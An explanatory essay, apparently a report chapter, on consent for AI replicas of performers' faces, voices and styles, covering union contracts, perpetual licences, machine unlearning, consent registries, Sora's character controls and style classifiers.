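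SAG-AFTRA's 2023 contract let producers dub with a replica without asking the actor. The 2026 contract reverses this for films and programmes that begin main photography on or after 1 July 2027, according to the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026). The new rule seems right, because audiences know that the star isn't speaking when a conventional dub uses another actor's voice, and a replica removes that clue.

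### Duration and old contracts

Greg Marston, a British voice actor, found in 2023 that a website was offering an AI version of his voice. The website said it had bought the voice from IBM, which had recorded Marston for a navigation system in 2005. His contract gave away the rights permanently, and he had signed it long before anyone could clone a voice from a recording.

Broad clauses of this kind are common. Contestants on *America's Got Talent* sign away their publicity rights forever, even for media that don't exist yet. American college athletes, many of them teenagers, gave similar rights to the NCAA, which runs college sport. *How the Right of Publicity, Privacy, and Personhood Should Guide Judicial Skepticism*, a 2026 article by Mundy-Jackson in a New York University law journal, describes both cases. The companies holding such contracts could now try to make deepfakes of the people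 who signed them, or sell the contracts to someone who would.

Mundy-Jackson argues that courts should refuse to enforce perpetual licences for deepfakes unless lawmakers tell them otherwise. The argument places the right of publicity somewhere between property and privacy. Lawyers usually treat it as property, which an owner can sell outright, but courts have never let creditors take it in a bankruptcy, though Ronald Goldman's estate tried to take O. J. Simpson's. Divorce courts don't divide it between spouses, and some states don't let heirs inherit it. In other states it survives death, so it isn't simply a form of privacy. Mundy-Jackson concludes that courts can limit its sale as they limit the sale of other things bound up with a person, such as body parts.

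Courts have traditionally refused to force someone to perform, even when the contract is clear. In 1852 an English court barred the soprano Johanna Wagner from singing at a rival theatre, but it would not order her to sing at the theatre that had hired her. A perpetual replica licence gets round this protection, because the company can produce the performance without the singer.

Buyers object that they need certainty, since a television company can't sell repeats of *Survivor* if any contestant can withdraw permission a few years later. Mundy-Jackson answers with American copyright law, which lets authors take back rights they sold, starting 35 years after the sale. Buyers know this and still pay well, and musicians including Paul McCartney have used the rule to bargain. Similarly, college sport kept growing after the NCAA gave up control of athletes' publicity rights and athletes began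 selling endorsements, in a market worth up to $1 billion by 2023.

The college example supports a narrower conclusion than the one Mundy-Jackson draws. It shows that athletes did better once a single powerful buyer no longer controlled their rights, but it is weak evidence about a retired news anchor with a good lawyer who wants to sell a replica for a large sum. If courts won't enforce the deal, buyers will offer that anchor less. A fixed maximum term, like the ten years in the NO FAKES Act, would let the anchor sell without being bound forever by one signature. For old contracts like Marston's, though, refusing to enforce the deepfake clause seems fairer. Nobody in 2005 set a price on a voice clone, so the company would lose only a windfall.

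### Withdrawing consent

Withdrawing an output permission is simple in principle. The service removes the person's entry from its list, deletes the clone or adapter, and refuses new requests, without changing the large model underneath. Hutiri and colleagues propose a checking system that would let rights holders change or cancel their terms at any time, or set them to expire.

Withdrawing consent is harder to handle when a customer has already started a project. Suppose a publisher has released six books of an eight-book series in a narrator's cloned voice when the narrator withdraws. Stopping at once would spoil the series for listeners and punish a publisher that did nothing wrong, while waiting for the last book might bind the narrator for years. A notice period, like the one ElevenLabs lets narrators choose, is a sensible compromise as long as the narrator knows its length before signing.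 The publisher should also be able to keep selling the finished books, much as a film stays on sale after an actor quits acting. But if a customer breaks the terms, for example by making the voice read propaganda, the narrator should be able to demand immediate removal.

Removing a contribution from a trained model is far harder. Each drawing in the training data slightly changes a huge number of weights, and the effect of each drawing depends on the changes made by earlier ones. No particular group of weights holds the illustrator's work, so the developer cannot remove it by deleting specific weights. The only certain remedy is to retrain the whole model without the drawings, and to do so again each time someone else withdraws.

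Researchers have tried methods that require less computation, known as machine unlearning. A typical one briefly trains the finished model further so that it does badly on the withdrawn material while keeping its other abilities. It can be hard to tell whether the model has lost the material or merely stopped producing it. Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues tested several such methods on language models in 2024. On average, the models that had kept their general abilities retained 21 percent of the knowledge they were supposed to lose. Zhang's team then compressed the models by storing each weight with less precision, a routine step that reduces the resources needed to run a model, and the figure rose to 83 percent.

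A regulator can order a company to delete the model instead. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission settled with Everalbum, a photo storage company that had used customers' pictures to develop facial recognition without proper consent. Everalbum had to delete the algorithms as well as the pictures. That was realistic for a small company's face recognition software, but a regulator is unlikely to order the deletion of a model with hundreds of millions of users because one illustrator has withdrawn consent.

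Permission for output is therefore like renting out a flat, while permission for training is closer to selling it. Contracts should describe and price them accordingly. A performer who lets a platform build a clone should also check whether the platform may use the same recordings to improve its general model, because deleting the clone wouldn't undo that training.

### Pay and the freedom to refuse

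Consent can be valid without payment. Holly Herndon let strangers use her voice for free and plainly meant to. Pay matters more when people make their living from their work, and one performer accepting a low price affects others.

SAG-AFTRA distinguishes replicas that a producer makes in the course of a job from independently created ones, which a performer might commission and license to several producers. Under the 2023 contract, performer and producer could agree on any fee for the independent kind. An unknown actor keen to be noticed might have licensed a replica for almost nothing, and the producer would have had no reason to hire anyone for the part. The 2026 contract sets the minimum at the daily rate for a live performer. It also requires residuals, the payments performers get when a production is reused, wherever a live performer would have earned them. This takes away a choice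 some actors might have wanted, but it protects colleagues who never agreed to compete with cheap replicas.

Existing arrangements are weakest on freedom to refuse. When asked whether a producer could refuse to hire someone who wouldn't consent to a replica, SAG-AFTRA told members that "the short answer is yes". The 2023 contract improved matters by ending surprise scans on set. It requires 48 hours' notice, or notice at hiring if that is later. An established star can use that time to negotiate, but a newcomer offered a first speaking role has little choice beyond accepting the scan or turning down the job.

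Performers have more power if they refuse together. In December 2025 the British union Equity asked members whether they would refuse digital scanning on set to secure AI protections. EconoTimes' *UK Equity Members Covered by Pact Film and TV Deals to Vote* (2026) reports a turnout of 75.1 percent, with 99.6 percent of voters prepared to refuse. A producer can replace one actor who won't be scanned, but would struggle to cast a film if three-quarters of actors refused. The ballot wasn't binding, so it doesn't show whether members would refuse with a job at stake.

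Refusing a scan also protects actors less than it did, because software can now build a replica from the film's own footage. The right to refuse has to cover the replica itself, however the producer makes it.

### Who may sign

A parent's consent can bind a child into adulthood. In 1983 New York's highest court held that the actress Brooke Shields could not cancel the consent her mother had given for photographs taken when she was ten. Mundy-Jackson finds it troubling that American courts seem unwilling to put meaningful limits on such deals. A parent's signature on a replica licence could cover performances the child never gave, in films made after the child has grown up. A licence that ended at 18 unless the person renewed it would solve most of the problem.

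A dead person's estate usually consents on their behalf. SAG-AFTRA's 2023 contract lets the union consent if a producer can't find the dead performer's representative, and the union has promised to first make sure that the producer has tried every reasonable way to find them. Some members asked why their consent shouldn't expire when they die. The union replied that the law protects a dead performer's likeness so weakly, particularly in films, that without the clause producers might not need anyone's permission.

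Consent from a performer or their heirs doesn't cover other actors whose work an AI replica replaces. The actor James Earl Jones approved an AI recreation of his Darth Vader voice before he died in 2024, and his family supported its use in the video game *Fortnite* in 2025. Other actors had imitated that voice in games for years. SAG-AFTRA filed a complaint against a subsidiary of the game's maker, arguing that the company should have bargained with the union before using AI in place of actors' work.

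According to SAG-AFTRA, the producer owns the footage and the replica made from it under American copyright law, and the performer's right to consent is an exception that the union won by bargaining. The producer therefore can't use the replica in a new film without the performer's consent. A studio that buys a bankrupt studio's archive should still need that consent, although the union warns that bankruptcy law may create exceptions.

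Some producers want an exception for emergencies. TBI Vision's opinion piece *How the UK’s film & TV industry can lead the world* proposes that if an actor dies or becomes incapacitated during a shoot, the producer should automatically have the right to finish the project with a replica and should pay the full fee. The concern is reasonable, since one death can put a whole crew out of work. But the producer knows about this risk when hiring the actor and can ask for consent then, so an automatic right would only matter for actors who would have refused.

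Works with many owners raise the opposite problem, since a single refusal can block everyone else. Hutiri and colleagues list the people who may hold rights in one music track, including several singers, a songwriter, a producer, sound engineers and the owner of a sampled recording. Copyright law already disagrees about what to do. In the United States one joint author can usually license a work without the others as long as they share the money, while in Britain all the co-owners must agree. Voices are easier, because each singer on a duet can decide about their own voice without deciding about the song. (Artists under contract to record companies may find that the company has a say too.)

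Folk songs and other traditional works may have no identifiable author, and the communities that look after them may not regard them as property. Hutiri and colleagues don't have an answer for these works, or for disputes between owners who want different terms. Under a strict opt-in rule, a service would refuse to imitate a tradition until someone could speak for it. Most traditions have no such person, and whoever claimed the role first would gain a power the community never gave them.

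### SAG-AFTRA's 2026 contract

Union contracts set minimum terms for consent so that performers don't have to negotiate alone. SAG-AFTRA's new film and television contract with the Hollywood studios runs from July 2026 to June 2030. Members approved it in June with 91.42 percent in favour, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval*. Only 19.25 percent voted, so fewer than one in five members actively supported the terms. The vote doesn't oblige anyone to agree to a replica, but every member's right to refuse one now depends on the contract's wording.

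The contract keeps the 2023 rules on consent for each use and closes several gaps in them. It confirms that a replica made from ordinary footage, without a scan, has the same protection as a scanned one. Producers may digitally alter a performance without new consent as long as they don't go beyond what was "scripted, performed and/or recorded", but "scripted" now refers only to a script that the performer had received by the last day of filming the scene. Otherwise a producer could rewrite the scene afterwards and claim that the replica followed the script.

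During a strike, producers may not use a replica if they would need consent and the performer could refuse to work. The 2023 contract had let them continue any use the performer had approved before the strike, which would have weakened the union's strikes, its main source of leverage.

Producers must also limit access to replicas to people with a legitimate business need, and take reasonable steps to prevent copying. If a producer sells a replica, it stays responsible for the contract's protections unless the union approves the buyer's finances and the buyer accepts the same obligations in writing. The performer therefore keeps the right to complain after a sale.

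Producers now need an "articulable business reason" before asking to scan someone, which should discourage them from scanning whole casts just in case. But they don't have to tell the performer the reason unless someone asks, and a performer who refuses can still lose the job.

The largest gap in consent is AI training. SAG-AFTRA said in 2023 that it couldn't win a ban, and the new contract requires notice rather than consent. A producer that licenses performances for AI training must tell the union and, on request, meet to discuss the licence, including "remuneration, if any". This applies only when an unaffiliated company pays for the performances to train a commercial system open to the public. As worded, the contract would let a studio train an in-house model on its own archive without telling anyone.

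The contract's rules on synthetic performers, AI characters that aren't recognisable as any real person, are also loose. Producers say they don't intend to use one in a human role unless it brings "significant additional value", including compared with a replica of a real actor. The contract doesn't define the phrase, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections*. The comparison at least gives producers a reason to prefer an actor who has consented and will be paid over a character that requires neither consent nor payment.

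The 2023 contract also has free-speech exceptions, which the published changes do not alter. A producer can use an independently created replica without consent if the law would protect the use as satire or commentary, or as part of a docudrama or biographical work. A producer could therefore use a replica of an actor in a film about the actor's life, even if the actor had refused to appear in it.

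### The Equity–Pact offer

After SAG-AFTRA's deal, Equity said it would "accept no less than the global industry standard on AI protections", according to *AI and the creative industries*, a briefing by the law firm Wiggin. Equity was negotiating with Pact, the trade body for Britain's independent film and television producers. In November 2026, the two sides announced an offer that covers featured artists and stunt performers. Equity recommended it to the almost 8,000 members who could vote, and the ballot closed on 30 November. If members accepted, the terms will apply from January 2027 to the end of 2029.

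The main change is that producers would need permission for each project in which they use an actor's replica. Cedar News' *Actors in UK to get more rights over their 'digital replicas'* (2026) contrasts this with the "blanket consent" that the offer would end. An actor who agreed to a replica in one series would have to agree again before it was used in a spin-off. Producers would also pay for using replicas, limit access to people with a business need, and not use replicas that require the performer's consent during a strike. As EconoTimes notes, these details come from The Guardian's reporting, because Equity's public summary mentions protection for digital likeness without setting out the terms. Whether consent for each project improves on a blanket clause will depend on how precisely producers must describe the use, since a single project can run for ten series.

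Equity's general secretary, Paul W Fleming, called the provisions "the best AI provisions in the business" (quoted in Creamer, 2026, *Equity secures AI protections for performers*), but the reported terms make that hard to accept. Equity had asked for informed consent before producers used performances to train AI, and it told members that the offer contains no explicit protection on this point. SAG-AFTRA members at least get notice of some training licences. A British actor could refuse a replica in every project and still have their performances used to train a model that competes with them.

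Both agreements also bind only the producers that sign them, not a fan with a voice-cloning tool or an advertiser overseas. The personality rights that Equity asked for in its open letter, on the day the ballot closed, would also bind the fan and the advertiser. Inquisitr's *Ian McKellen and Kate Winslet sign letter seeking AI replica rights* (2026) quotes the letter's complaint that replicas "can be generated by anyone and made to do anything".

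## Checking permission before generating

A film producer can take days or weeks to ask an actor for permission to use their replica, but a generative AI service has only a few seconds, so its software has to look up permissions that people gave in advance. It needs to establish who gave each permission, what terms they set and which person each new request is about. A mistake on any of these can produce a replica that the person did not agree to.

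### Proving that the uploader is the person

Anyone can download an interview with an actor and upload it to a cloning service, so having a recording doesn't show that the actor gave permission. Services can ask for a live capture instead, such as the timed reading that ElevenLabs requires. If the service picks the text, old recordings of the actor are unlikely to contain the right words, and the time limit makes the reading harder to fake. Software can then convert the reading and the uploaded recordings into lists of numbers that describe each voice, and accept the speaker if the lists are similar enough.

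The company has to decide how similar two voices must be to count as a match. Suppose 100,000 genuine narrators and 1,000 impostors apply, and the check wrongly rejects 2 percent of the narrators and wrongly accepts 1 percent of the impostors. It would turn away 2,000 narrators and admit ten impostors. A stricter setting would admit fewer impostors but turn away more narrators, including some whose voices have changed through illness. Randy Travis, whose voice was replicated for a new song after a stroke, might not get through a timed reading. A service that wants to include people like Travis needs another way to verify them, such as having staff check documents and speak to the family.

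A live capture links a recording to a living person but doesn't verify that person's name. This matters when customers request a likeness by typing a name, but makes little difference when they choose a voice from a catalogue by listening to samples. The American actor Chris Evans and the British broadcaster Chris Evans could both pass a live check and truthfully register under the same name. If the service checked only the name, the broadcaster's permission would also let customers generate the actor's face.

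YouTube asks for a government ID and a short video selfie from creators who want it to look for AI-generated videos of them, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI puts more guardrails on celebrity likenesses after Cranston leads pushback*. The feature covered faces but not voices when YouTube began extending it to all creators in its partner programme in October 2025. YouTube searches for these videos after they are published, so creators have to hand over an ID and a face scan just to find videos they might object to.

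A service that follows a strict opt-in rule needs reference pictures only from people who want to be replicated, so people who want nothing to do with AI don't have to submit any. When a customer uploads a photograph, the service can refuse any real face that doesn't match someone who has agreed, without identifying the person.

### From request to payment

Suppose an actor has passed these checks and stored licensing terms with a service. Customers may use the actor's face and voice in advertisements in Europe until the end of 2028, for 500 euros per advertisement, but not in advertisements for alcohol or politics. A customer types the actor's name and asks for a 30-second olive oil advertisement for Spanish television.

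The software must first detect that a request concerns a real person. This is easiest when customers type a name, but they may also describe someone without naming them, or upload a picture or recording. A rule against depicting anyone outside the registry protects people only when the software detects such references. Otherwise, it generates the video without checking the registry, as though the customer had invented the character.

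The software then compares the request with the terms. Olive oil isn't alcohol, Spain is in Europe and the date is before the end of 2028, so the request passes. If the customer hadn't mentioned where the advertisement would appear, the software would have to ask, and it couldn't verify the answer. Someone who promises to show a video only at a private party can still post it online. Limits on content are easier to enforce than limits on publication, because the service can inspect the prompt and the finished video but not what the customer does next.

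The service should check the generated video as well as the prompt, since a model can produce a famous face that the prompt didn't name. OpenAI's video app Sora checked prompts, video frames and audio transcripts for harmful content, according to *Creating with Sora safely* (OpenAI, 2026). A service could look for unlicensed faces and voices at the same points.

The service then labels the file. Sora embedded C2PA metadata, an industry-standard signature that records where a file came from, and many of its videos carried a moving watermark with the creator's name. Many websites strip metadata from uploaded files, but OpenAI also kept search tools that could trace a picture or a sound back to Sora.

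Finally, the service logs the request, the terms that allowed it and the file it produced, then charges the customer and credits 500 euros to the actor. If the actor later sees an advertisement they don't remember approving, the service can use the log to check whether it is licensed, and if so who ordered it.

### Two agents and a registry

Hutiri and colleagues designed a system like this. It uses AI agents, which are programs that rely on an AI model to carry out several steps on their own. The user interacts with a User Intent Agent, which works out what the user wants and identifies the works and people in the request. An Opt-in Agent determines whether anyone holds rights in them and compares the request with the terms in a Consent Registry. Users can't include a person or work that isn't in the registry, and the service generates nothing until the Opt-in Agent approves the request.

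The design sorts the parts of a request by role. A descriptor is the subject matter, a transformation is what the user wants done to it, and a qualifier sets the quality, audience or purpose of the output. In a request for "a photograph in the style of Studio Ghibli for an Instagram post", the photograph is the descriptor, the style is the transformation, and the Instagram post is the qualifier. Rights holders can therefore set different permissions for different roles. A singer could allow people to use their voice on new songs but not to alter their old recordings, and could charge more for commercial use.

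Hutiri and colleagues work through a request to create a song from Adele's "Rolling in the Deep" with Grimes's voice. The User Intent Agent identifies the song and the singer, and the Opt-in Agent looks up both in the registry. The song isn't registered. Grimes's entry permits people to use the voice and combine it with original material, but doesn't permit applying it to somebody else's song, so the Opt-in Agent refuses. The User Intent Agent then explains what Grimes does allow and suggests changing the request, for example by uploading a song of the user's own.

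The request would have failed even if Grimes allowed covers, because Adele's song was not registered. If Adele's publisher and record company registered it and agreed to every use, Grimes's terms would still block the request, so the user needs permission from both sides.

This is stricter than the rule for human singers. Under American copyright law, a band can record its own version of a song that is already on sale without asking the songwriter, as long as it pays a fee set by law. A singer who sounds like Grimes could record "Rolling in the Deep" on those terms. There is good reason to give Grimes a veto over the replica of her voice, but it's less clear why a licensed voice shouldn't be allowed to sing a song that any human may cover. The registry could treat the legal right to make a cover as permission to use the song, and require the singer's permission only for the voice.

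The design has a more serious weakness in how it handles uploads. Hutiri and colleagues count a user's own photo or song as original and treat consent to its use as implied. That makes sense for a photo the user took of their garden, but not for one they took of a neighbour who hasn't agreed to its use. The design would need a separate check for other people's faces and voices in uploads.

Requests for a whole genre or era are also difficult, because nobody can consent on behalf of anime or baroque painting. Hutiri and colleagues suggest steering these users towards particular artists who have opted in, though they don't know how best to do it. A generic request may also produce something close to one artist's work. The registry can't detect this, because detection requires a style classifier, which scores how closely an output matches a known artist's style.

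Hutiri and colleagues worked through the Grimes example only in theory, and they acknowledge that nobody has established how accurately software can verify consent and follow the terms. If the agents caught 99 percent of references to people who hadn't agreed, a service that received a million such requests a day would still fulfil 10,000 of them. Some users would also deliberately look for errors, so a test with ordinary prompts would probably overstate the system's accuracy.

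They leave open who should own the registry and how it would work across countries with different laws. They also expect well-known artists to benefit most, because users have to request a specific artist and will usually choose one they have heard of. An illustrator with a few hundred followers could register detailed terms and never receive a request.

### GrimesAI

The example is based on terms Grimes offered in spring 2023, when the singer and CreateSafe, a company that develops software and manages artists, opened a website called Elf.Tech. Users could upload or record a vocal and convert it into Grimes's voice. They could sell the results if they gave up half of the master royalties, which come from the recording rather than the words and melody. Hot Press reported that Grimes asked users to "be tasteful" and said that only extreme uses, such as a Nazi anthem, would lead to a ban.

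CreateSafe required users to have the rights to everything in a released recording except the voice. Anyone who wanted to release a song through another label or distributor had to request approval first. In June 2023, TuneCore, which delivers musicians' recordings to streaming services, agreed to distribute the songs, according to Music Business Worldwide's *TuneCore partners with Grimes to distribute AI collaborations*. But TuneCore doesn't allow covers that use the voice, so the request for "Rolling in the Deep" would also have failed under the real terms.

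GrimesAI applied its ban on covers later than Hutiri and colleagues propose. The website gave users an ordinary audio file that they could edit in any music software, and the ban took effect when they tried to release the song. Payment also relied on the user. TuneCore's *Vertrieb von Kollaborationen mit GrimesAI*, the German version of its instructions, tells users to add Grimes as a collaborator and set the share to 50 percent. The share would be the same for a song with one line in Grimes's voice as for a song that used it throughout.

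This arrangement suited Grimes, who wanted people to experiment and objected only to the worst uses. It would be much less suitable for a narrator who wanted to approve every text, because the user would already have the audio by the time anyone checked.

By 24 May 2023, a few weeks after the launch, users had made more than 15,000 vocal tracks and submitted more than 300 finished songs to streaming services. With about one song for every 50 tracks, most people were probably just playing with the tool. Later that year the total passed 1,000 songs, and Grimes offered more than 200 of them to video makers through the music library Slip.stream, according to NME's *Grimes makes over 200+ GrimesAI Records available for content creators to use*. These figures count songs rather than money, so another singer can't use them to judge what the same terms would be worth.

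### The Human Consent Standard

GrimesAI needed to store only one singer's terms. A service that checks everyone's terms would need a shared registry. The one with the most famous backers comes from RSL Media, a nonprofit that the actor Cate Blanchett founded with Nikki Hexum, Doug Leeds and Eckart Walther. RSL Media published its Human Consent Standard in May 2026 and has since renamed itself the Human Consent Foundation. The standard is a common format in which people state what AI systems may do with them and their work. Its text was public at the launch but not yet final, according to heise's *Hollywood heavyweights support new rights standard for AI systems*.

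The Human Consent Standard grew out of Really Simple Licensing, an earlier format that websites use to publish terms for AI companies. Those terms apply to content at a particular web address, so they don't cover copies on other sites. The newer standard attaches the terms to the person or work "wherever it appears", as Venable's *A New Framework for AI Permissions in Entertainment* (2026) explains. This would spare people from objecting site by site, but it is harder for AI companies to follow, because their software has to work out who is in a photograph before it can look up that person's terms, whereas it can read a web address directly.

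The registry opened on 23 June 2026 with an event at the European Parliament in Brussels. According to RSL Media's *Actor and Producer Cate Blanchett and EU Parliament Member Eva Maydell Launch* (2026), people verify their identity, receive a Human Consent ID and choose one of the three permission levels, from green (allowed) to red (prohibited), for their name, image, voice, movement and other aspects of their identity. They can direct enquiries to their agent or union if they have one. RSL Media planned to add creative works, fictional characters and trademarks later.

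Gizmodo's *Cate Blanchett Launches ‘Human Consent Registry’ to Help Protect Your Likeness* reported that anyone in the United States or the European Union could sign up for the registry at launch. The form asked for a name, a profession and an identifier such as a website or social media account. Gizmodo pointed out that registrants give a lot of personal data to a third party that has no apparent way to make AI companies comply.

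No law obliges AI companies to check the registry. Henning explains in *Cate Blanchett launches AI ‘consent’ tool in Parliament* that it works only if companies agree to follow it. Blanchett acknowledged that "a registry will not solve all the problems overnight". The director Steven Soderbergh, who supports the project, called it "a persuasive mechanism to do the right thing", according to Montero Lopez (2026) in *Consenting adults*. Some technology companies at the Brussels event still worried that such projects would put European firms at a disadvantage.

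Venable expects companies to join for the sake of their reputations. So far there is little evidence that they will. The Human Consent Foundation's website lists mostly actors as supporters, along with the talent agency CAA and the Music Artists Coalition, but no AI developers. The head of Flawless, which makes AI tools for films, praised the registry at its launch. But Flawless sells to studios that already have contracts with their actors, and the registry matters most for services that let strangers generate anyone's likeness.

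An entry might still be useful as evidence. According to Newman (2026), in *Actor Blanchett urges use of consent registry in EU*, the registry would produce timestamped records of people's choices and of later uses, which regulators and rights holders could rely on. A company that never consults the registry presumably won't report its uses either, so the records of use will be most complete for companies that behave well. The records of choices are more valuable, because a company can hardly claim it couldn't have known about a refusal that anyone could have looked up.

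Venable suggests that if the NO FAKES Act passes, a company's failure to check the registry might help to prove that it knowingly disregarded someone's rights. But the bill, as drafted, would put more pressure on websites that host replicas than on the services that generate them. Henning thinks that in Europe, the registry could become one way of recording creators' objections to training once it covers creative works. But technology companies and copyright holders have made little progress in their talks on a technical method.

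The registry also doesn't by itself protect people who never register. Under the rule that Hutiri and colleagues propose, a red entry is redundant, because the service would refuse to generate an unlisted person's likeness anyway. The foundation could apply that rule by requiring companies that use the registry to refuse to generate the likeness of anyone who isn't in it.

Competing standards make the task harder for registrants and companies. Venable lists five other protocols for AI permissions, several of them limited to web content. In July 2026, the San Francisco company Authentic Interactions (2026) launched a Digital Likeness Directive, which it also describes as an open standard that gives people control over AI recreations. Somebody who refuses in only one system might look undecided to a company that checks only another. This would be harmless under a rule that treats silence as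 refusal, but under an opt-out rule each new standard adds another place where people have to object.

### Sora

OpenAI ran the largest public trial of consent checks for faces with its Sora app, released in September 2025 for making and sharing short AI-generated videos. To appear in videos, users recorded their face and voice and chose who could use the resulting likeness, which OpenAI called a cameo. OpenAI renamed the feature "characters" after Cameo, a company that sells personalised celebrity videos, sued over the name.

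The owner of a character had more control than a narrator in ElevenLabs' catalogue. They could see every video that included the character, including other people's unpublished drafts, and delete any of them. They could withdraw access at any time without notice. Optional settings limited changes to their appearance and kept them out of embarrassing situations. For people who opted in, this was close to what the norm requires, except that nobody paid them.

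Protection for everyone else worked less well. OpenAI's policy from the start was that living people had to opt in, but at launch Sora generated videos of the actor Bryan Cranston, who hadn't. Cranston complained to SAG-AFTRA, and in October 2025 OpenAI issued a joint statement with the union and others in Hollywood, promising stronger safeguards against replicating people who hadn't opted in. Sean Astin, the union's president, said that "opt-in protocols are the only way to do business". The episode mainly led OpenAI to enforce its existing rule for living people, and it took a complaint from a well-known actor with a union. Someone without fame or a union would have had far more trouble getting a response.

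Dead people couldn't record a character, and OpenAI didn't at first require anyone else to consent on their behalf. Users made videos of Princess Diana, Kurt Cobain, Tupac Shakur and Malcolm X, and one that showed Martin Luther King Jr. stealing from a grocery store. Robin Williams's daughter asked fans to stop sending her videos of her father, calling them "over-processed hotdogs out of the lives of human beings". OpenAI blocked videos of King and said that a recently deceased person's representatives could ask it to exclude that person's likeness.

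OpenAI applied an opt-in rule to living people and an opt-out rule to the dead. It defended this by citing free speech, which is a fair point about historical figures, but the videos that caused the outcry mostly mocked people whose children or friends are still alive. OpenAI could have required an estate's permission for anyone who died within, for example, the past 70 years and left earlier figures open. That would have protected the Williams family without their having to ask, though it would also have blocked some legitimate satire of recent politicians.

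By March 2026 OpenAI had also begun to let users make videos from photographs of family and friends, as long as they attested that the people pictured had consented. This was a much weaker check than a live capture, because the person in the photograph didn't have to do anything or even know about it. To compensate, OpenAI set stricter content limits than it applied to characters, with even tighter limits for pictures of children, and put a watermark on every shared video. The limits could prevent some of the worst videos, but a harmless video of someone who would have said no still lacks consent. The photograph option also weakened the protection that characters offered, since a user whose friend wouldn't share a character could upload a photograph of the friend instead.

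OpenAI announced on 24 March 2026 that it was closing the Sora app, a day after publishing its description of these safeguards. The app went offline on 26 April. AP (2026) noted that OpenAI had restricted videos of public figures such as Michael Jackson and the children's television host Mister Rogers "only after an outcry from family estates and an actors' union". These events do not establish that failures of consent caused the closure.

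OpenAI seems to have closed Sora for commercial reasons, though complaints about consent may have made the business less attractive. The worst complaints came in October, and OpenAI responded with new safeguards and kept the app running for five more months. During that time it allowed more uses of real people's pictures, which a company retreating under pressure over consent would be unlikely to do. OpenAI gave no reason in its short farewell message. Disney, which had agreed in December to license its characters to Sora, said it respected OpenAI's decision "to exit the video generation business and to shift its priorities elsewhere", AP reported.

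Disney's licence covered more than 200 characters but excluded the faces and voices of the actors who played them. A studio can by itself license a character it owns, but licensing a performer's likeness requires that performer's consent.

Owners also lost the controls that came with their characters when the app closed. Before then, they could find and delete videos on Sora that included them. Copies that users had downloaded and posted elsewhere are still online, and people who agreed to appear in them now have to ask each website to take them down.

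## Recognising a style: classifiers and refusal training

A service can look up a name in a consent registry, but customers can ask for an illustrator's style without naming the illustrator. They might upload three of the illustrator's drawings and ask for a fourth, or describe the flat pastel colours and heavy outlines. To refuse these requests reliably, the service needs a style classifier to check the output.

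Styles are harder to check than faces. A service can refuse to generate any real face it has no permission for, but it can't refuse every unfamiliar style, because every picture has a style and most styles don't belong to one person. To protect an illustrator's style, the service needs a collection of their drawings to compare its outputs with. It must either copy the drawings without consent or wait for the illustrator to send them in, which puts the burden on the illustrator, as an opt-out rule does.

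### Turning a picture into numbers

A style classifier starts with an encoder, a model that converts a picture into a list of numbers called a vector. Each vector can be treated as an arrow, and the program compares two pictures by the angle between their arrows. The usual measure, cosine similarity, is 1 if the arrows point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. For arrows of length 1, the program calculates it by multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. With only two numbers per picture, (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) have a similarity of 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96, while (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6) have a similarity of 0. Real encoders use hundreds of numbers, and no single one stands for anything as simple as "heavy outlines".

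Most image encoders learn from captions, which mainly describe what a picture shows, so they tend to place two pictures of dogs close together whoever drew them. Developers have to retrain the encoder to respond to style. The best-known result is the Contrastive Style Descriptor (CSD), which Somepalli, Gupta and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Measuring Style Similarity in Diffusion Models*. They collected 511,921 captioned images from the web, using 3,840 tags for artists, movements and media such as watercolour. They then trained the encoder to place pictures that shared any tag closer together than pictures that shared none. The training formula magnifies small differences in similarity, so a pair whose similarity is 0.2 higher counts for about seven times as much.

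The team also trained the encoder to treat a picture and a flipped, rotated or resized copy of it as the same style. They left out the blurred and recoloured copies that developers often use to train ordinary encoders, because blurring or recolouring a picture changes its style.

To check an output, a program can average the vectors of an artist's known works and measure how similar the output is to that average. It attributes the output to the artist if the score passes a threshold. After looking at generated pictures for 96 artists, Somepalli's team suggested that a score below 0.5 means the artist's style is absent and a score above 0.8 strongly indicates that it is present.

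### The first tests

In 2024 the team tested CSD on about 80,000 paintings by 1,119 artists. For each of 16,006 paintings, the program searched the others for the most similar one. It found a work by the same artist 65 percent of the time, while guessing would have succeeded about once in 1,100 attempts. It often confused Claude Monet with Gustave Loiseau and Alfred Sisley, who also painted Impressionist landscapes, and Picasso with Braque. In a smaller test, 30 untrained people did worse than CSD and most of the other programs at picking out two works by one artist.

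A classifier can recognise an artist more reliably from several pictures than from one. Moayeri, Basu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Artistic Copyright Infringements in the Era of Text-to-Image Generative Models*, trained a classifier on paintings by 372 artists. It named the right artist for 72.8 percent of single paintings. When it classified a set of paintings by each artist, and named an artist only if at least half the predictions agreed, it identified 89.3 percent of the artists correctly. A service has to decide about each output as it appears, so it can combine predictions this way only when it reviews a customer's account over time.

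The same researchers built a second classifier whose decisions can be explained, as a refused customer or a judge would want. It labels each picture with plain terms and looks for combinations that few artists share. For example, only Loiseau's paintings repeatedly combined the labels for landscape, simple colours and Impressionism. This classifier was less accurate than the first, correctly identifying 61.6 percent of artists.

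Both teams got much lower figures for generated pictures. When Somepalli and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion for a painting in a named artist's style, CSD's closest match came from the right artist for 24.5 percent of pictures. With longer prompts written by users, this fell to 5.7 percent. Moayeri and colleagues' voting classifier recognised the intended artist for 20.2 percent of artists. These figures combine failures of the classifier with failures of the image model, which may have imitated the artist badly. For instance, the popular fantasy illustrator Greg Rutkowski scored low, but the developers had reportedly left his work out of the training data.

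### Artists who resemble each other

*Identifying Prompted Artist Names from Generated Images* (Su, Shechtman and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger test, using 1.95 million generated pictures and a record of which of 110 artists each prompt had named. No method identified the artist correctly more than 91 percent of the time in any part of the test, and most did worse on long prompts, in which the artist's name has less influence. The best programs for deciding whether a prompt had named any artist were right 92.5 percent of the time for short prompts and 70.7 percent for long ones, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

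Training on pictures from one image generator didn't make the classifiers better at judging pictures from another. This is manageable for a service that checks only its own outputs, as long as it retrains its classifier whenever it changes its image model. A website that accepts uploads from anywhere would have to keep its classifier up to date with every generator.

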